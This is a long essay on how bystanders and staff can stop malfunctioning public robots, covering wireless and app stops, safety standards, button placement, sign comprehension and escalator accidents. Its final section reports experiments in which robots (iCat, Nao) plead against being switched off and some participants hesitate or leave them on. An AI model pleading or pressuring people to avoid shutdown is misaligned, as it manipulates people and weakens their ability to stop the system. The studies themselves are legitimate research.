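A restaurant might want stop endpoints of this kind at the front desk, in the kitchen and with the floor manager. Any of the three could then halt the robot, but all three devices would have to keep checking in, so a flat battery in the kitchen would also halt it. If each link failed once a week, the robot would stop about three times a week from link failures alone. It would also be awkward to change the set of endpoints during a shift, because doing so while the motors are on cuts their power abruptly.

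Spot's motors would not start without this service set up until version 3.3 of the software made it optional. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* describes a newer, overlapping system that can be used with no e-stop configuration at all. According to the company's *Release notes*, Spot, its tablet and the Orbit fleet software now use that system, which unifies what the robot does when it loses contact. The newer system also overlaps with an older function, AutoReturn, which makes the robot walk back the way it came after losing contact. That is sensible on an empty inspection route, but in a crowd, a person who had switched off a tablet to make the robot stop would be alarmed to see it walk away.

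Whatever its timing, a heartbeat shows only that a device is switched on and within reach. A tablet lying on the bar can keep sending the signal while the robot hits a customer. In Cupertino, a heartbeat between the phone and the robot would have made no difference while the connection held.

With hold-to-run control, the machine moves only while somebody holds a button down. Bu and colleagues used it for the trash barrels, whose motors idled by default. If the driver drops the gamepad, faints or runs to help someone, the robot stops. The enabling device on a factory robot's pendant works on the same principle. A wireless hold-to-run button needs a watchdog too, because the signal that someone has let go might not reach the robot.

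Hold-to-run also takes up one person per robot for as long as it moves, which is hard to justify for a robot that is supposed to save labour. It seems reasonable for a five-minute dance in a dining room, where an employee would stand nearby holding down a button and let go to end the dance.

A remote stop control doesn't directly help bystanders. Bu and colleagues considered a physical button on a mobile robot counter-intuitive and relied on one the researchers held. Because the researchers were hiding, a pedestrian with a foot under a barrel wouldn't have known who to shout to. The risk was small with light research robots and attentive drivers, but a company that did the same with a heavier machine would need someone the pedestrian can see.

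### A red button that isn't connected

Standards allow wireless stop devices, but not as the only emergency stop. IEC 60204-1 requires the control system to check the wireless link automatically, either continuously or at suitable intervals. The system must warn the operator when the signal or battery is getting weak, and stop the machine if the link is lost for longer than the risk assessment allows. Restoring the link must not by itself reset an emergency stop. The instructions must tell people to reset a stop made from a wireless device only when they can see that the reason for it has gone.

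ISO 13850 also requires at least one emergency stop to be permanently available on the machine if others are on detachable or wireless controls, so a robot's only emergency stop can't be on a handheld unit. A robot whose only stop button is in an app breaks this rule if the manufacturer calls that button an emergency stop. If the manufacturer calls it an ordinary stop command, the rule doesn't apply, but the manufacturer has to justify in its risk assessment why the robot needs no emergency stop.

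Both standards also deal with stop buttons that look active but are not. A wireless control with a large red mushroom button may be out of range, uncharged or paired with another machine. Someone who sees a robot arm crushing a colleague may press the button, wait for the arm to stop, and press again before looking for another control. The inactive button delays that search by several seconds.

ISO 13850 requires the designer to take at least one of three measures against this. The button can light up in colour only while it is active, a cover can close over it when it is inactive, or the site can provide proper storage for controls that nobody is using.

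An app can grey out its stop button or replace it with a warning the moment the connection drops, which a plastic mushroom-head button can't do. But only someone looking at the screen will see the change. A waiter whose phone disconnects in an apron pocket won't know the stop is unavailable until they need it. Vibration or a loud tone when the link fails would be a better warning, and would come closer to meeting the electrical standard.

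Reliability is also a problem, because an app on an ordinary phone shares its processor with messages, games and system updates. A manufacturer would find it hard to show that the whole chain reaches performance level c, which an emergency stop needs. A heartbeat signal helps if the phone freezes completely, because the robot stops when it no longer receives it. It doesn't help if the app's screen freezes while another part of the app keeps sending the signal.

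### Where makers put the stop

Manuals and field reports show a wide range of arrangements:

| Machine | Stop on the body | Stop elsewhere | Who on the spot could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiR wheeled transport robot | Red emergency buttons | Pause command | Anyone who finds a button |
| Doosan industrial arm | None by default; customers can add buttons | Emergency button on the handheld pendant | Workers near the pendant |
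| Boston Dynamics Spot | Button at the rear | Software stop on a tablet or another registered device | Anyone who can get behind it, and whoever holds the device |
| New York trash barrels | None; the researchers chose hold-to-run instead | Button on a gamepad | The hidden drivers |
| Cupertino humanoid | Unconfirmed | Phone app, or a remote control in one report | The employee with the device |

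Of these machines, Spot has the most complete set of stop controls. DroneDeploy's *E-Stop* describes a physical button at the back of the body that cuts power to the motors, and a software stop with a similar effect. Someone with the tablet can stop the robot from across a yard. Anyone else can walk round and press the button, but they can't see it from the front, and they have to touch a machine that may drop as its motors lose power.

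Handheld remotes avoid many of a phone's problems because they have no lock screen or other apps, but an operator can still lose hold of one. On 7 September 2026, during a test in the Chinese city of Shaoxing, a humanoid kicked the remote out of its operator's hand, according to RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026). The operator dodged a second kick and was unharmed. The developers blamed either a failure in the control system's feedback or a badly calibrated motion sensor. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) names the Chinese Academy of Sciences as the developer, but reports disagree on who made the robot.

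The operator in Shaoxing was an engineer running a test, not a bystander, and was already holding the remote when the robot kicked it away. A hold-to-run button, which lets the robot move only while someone presses it, would have stopped the robot as the remote was knocked loose. If the remote had only an ordinary stop button, the kick would have left the engineer unable to use it. A wrist strap would also help and costs almost nothing.

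A voice command could supplement a stop button, but it would be a poor choice as the only control. Strangers already shout "stop" at machines, and shouting works from several metres away and needs no free hand, so it could help somebody whose arms are trapped. But a person who has been hit hard may not be able to speak, and the robot's microphones would have to pick out the word in whatever language the guest speaks, over the noise of a dining room and the robot's own music. Setting the system to react to anything that sounds like "stop" would catch more real emergencies, but it would also halt the robot whenever a parent at the next table told a child to stop.

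### How long does a stop take?

The time from the start of a hazard to standstill is a sum:

time to stop = notice + decide + reach + operate + machine's stopping time.

The figures below are invented and describe an employee standing two steps from a dancing humanoid. For the app, the robot's stopping time includes 0.3 seconds for the message to arrive.

| Seconds | Button on the body | App, phone in pocket | App open in the hand |
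|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Decide | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reach | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Operate | 0.5 | 11.0 | 1.0 |
| Machine's stopping time | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Total** | **4.5** | **16.8** | **3.8** |

Operating the app takes 11 seconds: 2 to unlock the phone, 3 to open the app, 4 to connect and 2 to find and press the stop. If the robot swings an arm once a second, it makes about four more swings before the button takes effect and about sixteen before the app does. An attendant who already has the app open can stop the robot slightly sooner with it than with the button.

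Based on the table's figures, a stop button on the phone's lock screen, with the connection permanently open, would save the 9 seconds spent unlocking the phone, opening the app and connecting, and cut the total to 7.8 seconds. Halving the app's stopping time from 0.8 to 0.4 seconds would hardly be noticeable. Neither change matters for a person who doesn't have the phone, because the reaching time includes finding the employee who does.

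The 1.5 seconds allowed for reaching the button is the most doubtful figure, because it assumes a clear path and flailing arms may block the way. On the Cupertino robot, a chest button would have been badly placed, but one at the back of the neck would have been next to the hand of the employee who was holding the robot there.

A remote desk can be faster or slower than either. An operator who is already watching the right camera may need only a few seconds, and doesn't depend on anyone in the street. If the operator is watching another robot, someone nearby has to call. A pedestrian might take 5 seconds to find the telephone number on the robot, 10 to dial it, 20 to get an answer and 15 to explain which robot it is and what it is doing. The operator might then take another 5 to check the camera and press stop. With the same 2 seconds to notice and decide and 0.8 for the machine, the total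 is about 58 seconds. Companies that run driverless cars also depend on remote support, with the added difficulty that the car may be in moving traffic.

A delay of nearly a minute is tolerable if a robot is blocking a wheelchair ramp, but far too long if it is dragging someone. Hiring more operators would shorten only the wait for an answer. A button on the robot that immediately opens a voice line and sends the robot's identity and position would save most of the 30 seconds spent in this example on finding the number, dialling and explaining.

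### The case for keeping control at a distance

The best argument for a stop control on a phone or remote is that it works from a distance. The man with the bleeding nose was close enough to touch the G1 because he was trying to steady it by hand. A person who can stop a flailing machine from five metres away doesn't have to get past its limbs, and may be more willing to try. On a strong humanoid with long arms, a button on the body could be the most dangerous control to use when it is most needed. The Shaoxing kick suggests that operators with a remote don't always keep their distance, but that is a matter of training.

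A remote control also allows a gentler stop than a bystander can make with a button that only cuts power. An operator who can see that nobody is in contact with the robot can make it sit down before cutting the power, as Spot's documentation recommends.

Companies also have a commercial reason to let only staff use the stop control. Any child can press a button on the outside of a robot, and repeated prank stops delay deliveries and let food go cold. Restricting the control to staff reduces false stops. It also lets the company record who stopped the robot and when, which helps if there is an investigation.

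It makes sense to restrict who can make a robot move, because a stranger with a phone could otherwise start a dance or drive the robot into the road. There is less reason to restrict who can stop it. A needless stop usually causes only delay, although stopping a robot on a tram track or a humanoid on a staircase can be more serious. In the employee's account of Cupertino, a single mistaken press started the "crazy dance", and it took three people and a search through a phone to end it, which suggests that the restaurant had made the dance too easy to start and too hard to stop. The app could have asked for confirmation before starting a vigorous dance near tables, and kept a stop button on the screen throughout.

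Wireless control works best as a second means of stopping the robot, which is the role the standards give it. An attendant with an open app or a hold-to-run button can stop the robot quickly while staying clear of its arms, and a button on the robot's body lets other people stop it when the attendant is away.

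## Can an untrained person find and recognise the stop control?

A stop button on the robot's body helps bystanders only if they can find it and tell what it does. No published experiment appears to have tested this with members of the public and a working robot. Manuals show where makers put the button, and researchers have tested how well people understand other safety signs, but neither shows how often a pedestrian who needs to stop a robot would succeed.

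### What makes a stop button easy to recognise

An emergency stop stands out through its size, location and colours, according to In Compliance Magazine. The button is commonly about 4 centimetres across. The German institute IFA wants people to recognise a fixed button from 5 metres away, where one of that size looks slightly smaller than the full moon. That is large enough on a plain white robot, but people could easily miss it on one that is painted red or covered in advertising, even with the yellow background that ISO 13850 calls for.

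The raised mushroom shape suggests pushing, but the markings on it can confuse people. On an engineers' forum, a contributor called Z. wrote that the release arrows on one stop button seemed to mean that a person must turn it to stop the machine. Passers-by may find such arrows confusing too, since even an engineer did.

There are also two different symbols for an emergency stop. ISO 13850 refers designers to an abstract one from the IEC. The other shows a hand above a button, and ISO registered it in 2011 for signs that mark where a button is. Geoffrey Peckham, who heads a safety-sign company, argued in *In Compliance Magazine* that the hand is far more intuitive, but cited no test. The entry for the hand sign in ISO (2023) lists no usable comprehension data. The entry also requires an extra text sign unless people have a manual, instructions or training, and a bystander has none of these.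 The hand sign is white on green, like an exit sign, so someone scanning a robot for something red may overlook it.

The stop control's position matters most to people who have stopped a similar machine before. Greater Cleveland RTA's *Escalator safety* advises passengers to learn where the shutoff buttons are before they ride, which is at the top and bottom of each escalator, on the right when facing the stairs. Anyone who learns this can find the buttons on the agency's other escalators, but robots have no such convention for where the stop control goes.

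The person who presses the button also needs to know that it has worked. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a workshop where dancers moved with robot arms while a second person stood by with a red button. When one arm came close to a dancer's thigh, the button operator cut the power and the arm froze with a loud clunk, which made the stop obvious to everyone in the room. A delivery robot often stands still anyway, so a bystander can't tell from stillness alone whether the button has worked or the robot is waiting for a gap in the crowd.

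Some stops could seem to have failed when they have worked. ROBOTIS's *Emergency Stop Button* describes a robot whose motors stop but hold their position, so that it doesn't slide down a slope. Someone trying to push it off a trapped foot would feel it resist. Another online manual, *Emergency Stop*, describes a robot that flashes a red light after the press and becomes easy to push, which is much better for someone who is trapped. But a second press releases the stop. This could be dangerous on a machine that takes a while to halt, because a frightened person who sees it still moving will probably press again. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* lists a stopping distance for the company's four-legged robot of up to about a metre on flat ground, and more on slopes.

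A robot could also use movement to show that it has shut down. For *It was Tragic* (2025), researchers worked with an animator to design a "falling asleep" gesture for an industrial arm, and all 15 people in a pilot study understood it. The gesture needs power and working software, so it suits an ordinary shutdown better than an emergency one.

A light combined with a sound may be more practical. In *Familiar Acoustic Cues for Legible Service Robots*, 120 participants judged how clearly a robot communicated where it was going, and light with sound was clearer than the same sound alone. Extra signals can also confuse people. *It's your turn!* (2021) found that, in a virtual parcel-packing task, combining pointing movements with arrows of light running down a robot's gripper seemed to make the robot's intention harder to understand. Neither experiment involved a stop control.

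### Below the neck, near the floor or on a remote

Pepper is a wheeled humanoid that greets visitors in shops and stations, and TIAGo is a wheeled robot with an arm. *Equanimity in HRI* (Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya, 2026) gives both as examples of robots with an emergency shutdown button. Pepper's is on its back, just below the neck, and TIAGo's is on its base, so someone who had learned to stop one would look in the wrong place on the other.

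Pepper's stop button is also out of sight, under a soft cover. Aldebaran's *PEPPER*, the maker's instructions, tells users to press through the cover. An owner who has read the page can do this easily, but a stranger sees only the robot's back. A stranger is more likely to notice the chest button, which the manual page *Pepper* locates under the tablet on the robot's front. A quick push on the chest button won't shut the robot down. Maxtronics' *Turning Pepper off* tells users to hold it for three seconds for a normal shutdown or eight for a forced one, and warns that Pepper may fall if it isn't in a safe position first. In the earlier example of the dancing humanoid, the whole stop took less than eight seconds with a body-mounted button.

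TIAGo's stop button is in plain view, but low. PAL Robotics' *Differential mobile base* shows it on a panel at the top rear of the base, with a screen, a power switch and an on/off button. The base is only about 30 centimetres high, according to PAL Robotics' *TIAGo Base handbook*, half the minimum height that ISO 13850 recommends for a hand-operated stop. An adult has to get behind the robot and bend down to reach the button, and in a crowd other people's legs may hide the panel. The base can also carry up to 100 kilograms, and a wide load may block the view of the panel.

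Some makers fit several stop buttons. *Care-O-bot 4 Safety* lists one on the front of the robot's torso, one on the rear and a wireless one. The TIAGo Pro has one on the torso, one on the base and a wireless one, and PAL Robotics' *TIAGo Pro power management and docking* notes that the robot works properly only when all three are released. If a stranger presses one and leaves, staff may have to check all three, but this is a small inconvenience compared with the benefit of letting people reach a stop from more than one side.

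Pudu Robotics' *Quick start guide* describes a robot waiter with an emergency switch on top, where people can see it from most directions unless something is covering it. In a guide to one of its robots, the humanoid maker AgiBot tells users to learn where the emergency stop is on the remote control, which doesn't help anyone who isn't holding the remote. Even people with the manual may not have had instructions for long. AgiBot (2026) added the section on emergency stops to the manual for its G2, a wheeled humanoid, in version 0.21 in February 2026, according to the manual's revision log.

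Clothing can hide a well-placed stop button. The humanoid in Cupertino wore an apron, and a restaurant that dresses its robot for a festival could cover the button without anyone noticing. Makers could prevent this by selling costumes with a hole for the button, or by putting the button somewhere clothes don't normally cover.

### What tests of safety signs can tell us

The nearest evidence on recognition, from studies of signs, is not encouraging. *Safety sign comprehension of fiberboard industry employees* asked 139 workers to pick the meaning of 22 standard signs from a list. On average, they chose correctly 66.6% of the time, with scores for single signs ranging from 22.5% to 98.6%. Thirteen of the signs reached the ISO pass mark of 67%, and only five exceeded the stricter American mark of 85%.

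*A comparative investigation of machine learning algorithms for predicting safety signs comprehension* found an average score of 57% for emergency signs. Only one sign in that study, "No smoking", reached both pass marks. The table gives some results from both studies.

| Sign | Correctly understood | Study |
|---|---|---|
| No smoking | 89.4% | *A comparative investigation* |
| Fire extinguisher | 81.2% | *A comparative investigation* |
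| First aid | 77.7% | *A comparative investigation* |
| Door slides left to open | 47.5% | *Safety sign comprehension* |
| Overhead obstacle | 35.0% | *Safety sign comprehension* |
| Do not use this lift | 16.6% | *A comparative investigation* |

For the sliding-door sign, 66 workers chose the right meaning, but 65 thought it meant the exit was on the left. In a fire, those 65 might walk past the door they needed. The signs that people understood well are mostly ones they see every week, and few people outside industry have often seen the hand-and-button sign.

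These scores can't simply replace p₃, the chance in the earlier formula that a person finds and recognises the control. The fibreboard workers had a list of possible answers, which made guessing easier, and they weren't under the pressure of an emergency. On a moving robot, people would also have to find the sign. However, a real red mushroom button may be much easier to understand than a drawing of one. I expect most adults would recognise the button once they saw it, and many fewer would find it on the back of a robot within a few seconds, but this is a guess that still needs testing.

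People may not look for a stop at all. In *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025), participants tried out an arm that they directed with their gaze. The group with prior experience of robots was concerned that the emergency stop was too far from the user, while the group without experience mostly described the tasks. This is a small observation from a study on another topic, but it fits the second of the five conditions, knowing that a stop exists.

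Railways have long tested whether people understand emergency controls, so robot makers have a precedent to follow. *Research into optimisation of emergency door release. Appendix D* (Freer, Summerskill and Richardson, 2002) reports comprehension tests from British research on emergency door releases. Familiarity with a machine doesn't remove the need for testing. *Passengers taking risks to catch their train* (Global Railway Review, 2017) reports research in which two thirds of the passengers interviewed didn't connect the door alarm with "stand back", although they must have heard it many times.

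### Raised hands, shouts and shoves

People who don't see a stop button will try something else. *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) summarises an earlier trial of a robotic trash barrel in which many people ignored the robot if they didn't want it near them, and others asked it to leave. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Fischer and Ju, 2025) analyses 274 encounters with two such barrels in New York and interviews with 65 people or groups. The researchers put up no signs and told the hidden drivers to respond to people's requests, so if a barrel rolled away when asked, it was because a human had heard. A passer-by could easily conclude that robots obey strangers, and be badly mistaken about the next robot they meet.

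None of those encounters was an emergency. In Cupertino, where the robot was hitting the table, the staff grabbed it. There seems to be no study of what strangers try first when a robot is hurting someone.

A raised palm is a natural candidate for a stop signal. *Enabling Intuitive Human-Robot Teaming Using Augmented Reality and Gesture Control* (2019) describes a robot that drops its current command when its human teammate shows it an open palm, but the teammate knows the gesture and works with the robot on a mission. *Body Gesture Recognition to Control a Social Robot* (2022) is aimed at people who are new to robots. Volunteers were recorded making gestures, including one for "stop", in the way that felt most natural to them.

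Hand signals are also easy to confuse. In the parcel-packing study, some participants tried to show a halted robot that they were ready by using signals they had learned earlier, such as thumbs up or palms up. A robot that recognised both sets of signals would have to distinguish an upturned palm, meaning "ready", from an outward palm, meaning "stop", when people may be waving their arms in alarm.

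Even an accurate gesture recogniser works only if the person is in the camera's view. Suppose it recognises 95% of the raised palms in view, but the camera covers only 120 of the 360 degrees around the robot. If people are equally likely to stand on any side, the robot responds to only about 32% of them. More cameras would help, but not if the person is lying under the robot or can't raise an arm. Speech can reach the robot from every side, but Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya point out that voice interfaces are often unreliable.

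Gesture and voice commands also lack most of what makes an emergency stop dependable. They usually pass through the same cameras, microphones and software that steer the robot, so a single fault could both cause an accident and prevent the robot from recognising the command to stop. A manufacturer can calculate how rarely a simple switch and its circuit will fail, but can hardly do the same for gesture and voice recognition across every combination of accent, gloves and lighting. The gesture vocabulary for newcomers also includes a "continue" signal that sets the robot moving again, so a second passer-by could undo the first one's stop, perhaps by accident.

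Standing in the way triggers a protective stop on many wheeled robots, but the stop may last only while the person stays there. The Care-O-bot 4 has laser scanners all round its base for this purpose, though a scanner at floor level may not detect that an arm is about to hit someone's head. Pushing the robot is less dependable. Han and colleagues note that Pennsylvania allows delivery robots weighing up to 500 pounds (about 227 kilograms) unloaded, which few people could move.

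A tap anywhere on the screen of Pudu's robot waiter makes it pause. This is an unusually good alternative to a stop button, because people are used to tapping screens and the target is far bigger. However, the *BellaBot User Manual*, for another robot waiter, gives a second tap as the way to resume, so if two diners both tap the screen to help, the robot sets off again. A pause that ignored further taps for ten seconds would avoid this.

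### Who can't use a waist-high red button

Wheelchair users can have trouble with a button's distance as well as its height, because their footrests can keep them from getting close to the robot. A low button like TIAGo's suits a small child better than one at chest height, but a seated person has to lean a long way down to press it. More people could use two buttons at different heights, or a long strip that works wherever someone presses it.

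A stopped robot can itself be a problem. Han and colleagues describe a wheelchair user who was blocked from leaving the road by a delivery robot that had stopped on a curb cut, the ramp between road and pavement. A stop button would not have helped her, because she needed the robot to move or somebody to be able to push it aside. Han and colleagues also interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, who felt that they had to compete with robots for space on the pavement. The interviews took place over video calls, so they are evidence of people's worries but not of which buttons they can reach. Robotics practitioners in the same study said that companies often deal with accessibility only after something has gone wrong.

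The red and yellow colouring doesn't help blind people find the stop button. In earlier research cited by Han and colleagues, blind and partially sighted people described service robots as "unfamiliar moving obstacles". A mushroom button is easy to recognise by touch, but finding it means running a hand over a moving machine. A quiet ticking from the button, like the one at many pedestrian crossings, could guide the hand to it, but the ticking would have to continue when the rest of the robot failed. Feedback needs the same care, because blind people would miss a flashing light and deaf people would miss a beep.

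*Assessing Graphical Robot Aids for Interactive Co-working* (2016) argues that clear symbols help people with dyslexia and people who don't speak the local language well. But when people have no instructions or training, ISO requires extra text beside its emergency-stop sign, which helps those who struggle to read the least. Testing and improving the symbol until most people understand it without words would serve everyone better than adding more languages to the label.

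### The Boston workshop's case for legibility

The September 2025 workshop in Boston treated legibility as a core safety requirement for public robots. MassRobotics developed the findings with the standards body ASTM International, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Urban Robotics Foundation. One argument in the findings is that people can learn what to expect from a lift because it has one obvious purpose, whereas a robot may change its role and behaviour with the situation. People may not know whether the robot is delivering, cleaning or watching them, so they can't easily tell when it is doing something wrong.

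This is a consensus among people who regulate, build and deploy robots, not an experimental result. Robots that show their purpose and status would help a bystander notice a hazard, but not find the stop control. MassRobotics invited public comments for a final report, which its website still described in July 2026 as forthcoming.

The published summary also favours baseline safety rules that specify an outcome and leave the design to the maker. Such a rule could require, for instance, that at least 80 of 100 passers-by, given no instructions, use the stop control to halt a slowly moving robot within ten seconds. With 100 people, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way, which is precise enough to distinguish a button that most people find from one that most people miss. The test would take a few afternoons in a shopping centre, and should include enough children,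 wheelchair users and blind people to report each group's results separately.

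## Would bystanders press the button, and would they misuse it?

Escalators have had emergency stop buttons within everyone's reach for decades, which makes them the closest thing to a long trial of public stop controls. Nobody seems to have collected the results systematically, and most of the evidence comes from individual accidents.

### More than twenty minutes at Davis station

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old carpenter, was riding a down escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. He lost his balance near the bottom, and the machinery caught his coat. Braddish's *Escalator accident* describes surveillance video of him trying to unzip the coat and pull free while the fabric tightened around his neck, before he collapsed.

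The escalator kept running, and more than a dozen commuters walked past. According to Perez, they were using the staircase beside it, and two of them briefly pulled at McCluskey before moving on. None of them pressed the marked stop button. The first call for help came after about 20 minutes according to Perez, or about 18 according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026). An employee of the transit authority, the MBTA, stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died in hospital ten days later.

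The escalator had a red button marked "STOP" at each end, and the MBTA said afterwards that anyone may press it in an emergency. A robot maker that did the same would do better than most of the makers whose manuals describe a button under a cover or behind the robot's legs.

The two riders in the video noticed McCluskey and were willing to touch him, but they tried to pull him free by hand while the steps were still moving. The employees in Cupertino did much the same when they held on to a dancing robot.

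### The campaign and the second entrapment

The video became public in mid-May. The MBTA then began running an announcement on the digital signs in its stations, according to Particle.news' *MBTA Rolls Out Escalator Safety PSAs After Davis Square Death*, a machine-written news summary. The announcement showed riders where the red buttons are and told them to press one and call 911 in an emergency.

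On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing after she fell backwards. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person ahead of her pressed the emergency stop. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. The woman went to hospital with an injured hand (Axios, 2026). The MBTA praised the rider who pressed the button, according to Elevator World's *Un incident sur les escaliers mécaniques du MBTA ayant entraîné la mort* (2026).

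Two cases can't show that the campaign worked. In July a rider was just ahead of the victim, close to both her and the button, while the people who passed McCluskey were on the stairs. The video had also been widely covered in the news, and about 50 people had held a vigil at the station, so a local rider could have learned about the button without looking at a sign. Some people had also pressed these buttons before the campaign. When an escalator failed at Boston's Back Bay station in 2021 and threw passengers on top of one another, one of them found and hit the red button, CBS News reported.

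News coverage also overrepresents cases in which nobody presses the button. The February case became famous because nobody did, whereas a quick press usually ends in a minor injury that few people hear about. In June 2026, passers-by in Cambridge, the city next to Somerville, stopped an escalator that had caught somebody's loose clothing, and the person was unhurt. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026), a notice mainly about the danger of loose shoelaces and straps, covers the incident in one paragraph.

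Nearby staff can also stop a machine quickly. At Rhode Island Avenue station in Washington, security staff at the foot of an escalator quickly switched it off after a rider fell in May 2026, according to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026). When the inspector visited in June, the station manager on duty didn't know about the accident.

| Accident | Who stopped the escalator | How soon | Outcome |
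|---|---|---|---|
| Back Bay, Boston, 2021 | A passenger | Not reported | Several people injured |
| Davis, February 2026 | A transit employee | More than 20 minutes | Death |
| Rhode Island Avenue, Washington, May 2026 | Security staff | Quickly | Injury from the fall |
| Cambridge, June 2026 | Passers-by | Not reported | No injury |
| Davis, July 2026 | The rider ahead | About 2 minutes | Injured hand |

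If half of all entrapments before the campaign ended with a quick press by a member of the public, the next one had an even chance of ending that way even without the signs. To detect a rise from 50% to 80% with reasonable confidence, the MBTA would need timings for nearly 40 entrapments from before the campaign and about as many from after it. Entrapments aren't that common, though Cambridge Day's *Man falls down Davis Square escalator, cutting head, requiring trip to hospital* lists earlier ones at Davis in 2008 and 2015. A timed drill with an actor would give an answer sooner.

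### What crowds do in an emergency

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied failures like the one in February as examples of the bystander effect, in which a person is less likely to help when others are present. In the best-known experiment, published by John Darley and Bibb Latané in 1968, students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom. One voice, actually a recording, began to sound like someone having a seizure. Of the students who believed that they alone could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

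These figures describe what one person does. The victim needs to know whether anyone at all will help. If each of n bystanders helps with probability q, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

P, the chance that at least one person acts, is 0.85 for one bystander at 85%, 0.86 for two at 62%, and 0.84 for five at 31%. The larger group in that experiment would therefore have made each person less likely to act but left the victim about as likely to get help. These figures assume that people act independently, which is fair for the students because they couldn't see one another. It isn't a fair assumption on a station staircase, where people can see everyone else walking on and may conclude that nothing is wrong.

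Evidence from real conflicts is more encouraging. Perez cites a 2020 study by Richard Philpot and colleagues, who watched CCTV recordings of public disputes in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten. A 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues found that the bystander effect was weaker in clearly dangerous emergencies.

The CCTV result is consistent with what happened at Davis. A street fight is loud and easy to recognize, while a man lying still at the foot of an escalator before dawn might be asleep. More importantly, the Philpot study counted people who did something to intervene, such as stepping between the parties or calming one of them down. By that standard, the two riders who pulled at McCluskey also intervened. A high rate of intervention helps a person under a robot only if the people who intervene know what to do.

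### Not noticing, not knowing, not daring

Bystanders may fail to press the button because they don't notice the emergency, don't know there is a button anyone may press, or don't dare to press it. These causes look the same on surveillance video but need different remedies. A field study of a stuck robot allows a rough estimate of how common each one is.

For *Peek into the ‘White-Box’*, researchers drove a white robot the size of a typical delivery robot around a university campus in Sydney and pretended that it had got stuck at a puddle. A pair of lenses on the robot then flipped open, and anyone who bent down to look through them could read about the problem. In 15.5 hours, passers-by helped the robot 29 times, or about once every half-hour on average. The researchers' estimates of foot traffic at the three locations imply that about 13,000 people went past, or roughly 450 for each act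 of help. Some of the 15.5 hours went on interviews and on driving the robot back to its starting point, and nobody was in danger, so people would surely respond faster to a scream.

The busiest path had nearly four times as many pedestrians per minute as the first location, but the robot received slightly fewer acts of help per hour there (1.8 compared with 2.2). The researchers also tried to attract attention, first with a waving flag and then with a two-note beep. The beep made more people look at the robot but didn't significantly increase help.

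The researchers interviewed 21 people who had looked at the robot and walked on. Nine hadn't realised it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine knew it needed help but left it alone. Five of them said the robot was somebody else's property. One of the five added that it would "just be rude to touch it", and two of the five were afraid of breaking something expensive. Three others felt unqualified and thought it was a job for professionals.

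Apart from three who were in a hurry, the 21 interviewees split evenly between people who didn't understand the situation and people who understood it but held back. All 21 had at least glanced at the robot, but most passers-by didn't notice it at all. Failure to notice was therefore the most common of the three problems, at least for a quiet robot with nobody under it. If someone were shouting beside the robot, few people should fail to notice, and concerns about property and expertise would matter more.

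Whether people see an emergency also depends on what they think is happening. In New York, a French couple who encountered Bu and colleagues' robotic trash barrels thought it was a prank and played along. A woman who saw one robot bump into the other to free it asked whether they were fighting. The customers who laughed and filmed in Cupertino may well have thought the flailing arms were part of the show. Even trained people explain warnings away. At DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, control-room staff attributed pressure alarms to a familiar condensate problem, as Perez recounts, while a release of toxic gas killed four workers.

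Many onlookers first try to find out who is responsible for the machine. A passer-by in Sydney kept looking around for the person in charge, even while a companion was dealing with the robot. On the New York plaza, a woman asked a man standing nearby whose trash cans they were, and he didn't know. Looking for the person in charge is sensible when a robot is merely stuck, but in an emergency it takes up time, and that person may be at a desk in another city. A notice that reads "Anyone may press this" would make the search unnecessary, provided that people read it.

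Training doesn't cure hesitation entirely. When an aircraft comes in to land too fast or too high, the rules usually require the pilots to abandon the landing and go around. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation report which found that pilots do so in only about 3% of these approaches. The rest continue even though they know the rule and have the authority to go around, presumably because the landing still looks as though it will work out. A shop assistant who sees a robot pressing against somebody's leg might likewise wait, expecting it to back off.

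Giving a particular person the job seems to help. In the dance workshops of *Somatic Safety*, the team assigned one person to each of the two robot arms, only to watch it and press its emergency stop if something went wrong. They agreed beforehand on when to press, and one of these operators froze the arm near a dancer's thigh. The operators also had to tolerate a lot, and one watched uncomfortably as a dancer brushed their back against a moving arm. A restaurant could give a waiter the same job while a robot dances, but there are no staff to do it on a pavement.

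Bystanders could also learn from one another. In Sydney, some people approached the robot only after seeing a different group do so. In New York, a woman who had used the barrels before gave an elaborate running commentary as she threw away her trash, apparently for the benefit of a puzzled onlooker. Knowledge of a stop button could spread this way too, although people would rarely see anyone use it.

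### Switching off a robot that objects

Most of the reluctance described so far concerns other people's property and opinions. People may also hesitate to switch off a robot that talks or has a face, because doing so can feel unkind.

In 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues tested how readily people would switch off a robot, using the iCat, a desktop robot with a cat's face. Participants played a game with the robot, which was either good or poor at it and either agreeable or disagreeable. The experimenters then told them to switch it off by turning a dial. The robot begged them not to, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial. Participants hesitated about three times as long when the robot was agreeable and good at the game as when it was disagreeable and poor at it.

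Aike Horstmann and colleagues ran a larger test of the same idea in 2018 with 85 participants and Nao, a humanoid about as tall as a toddler. Half of the participants had a friendly session with the robot, and the other half had a businesslike one. At the end, the experimenter told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of each group, Nao then objected that it was afraid of the dark. Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 left the robot on. The other 30 switched it off, but took about twice as long as the people who heard no objection, all of whom switched it off.

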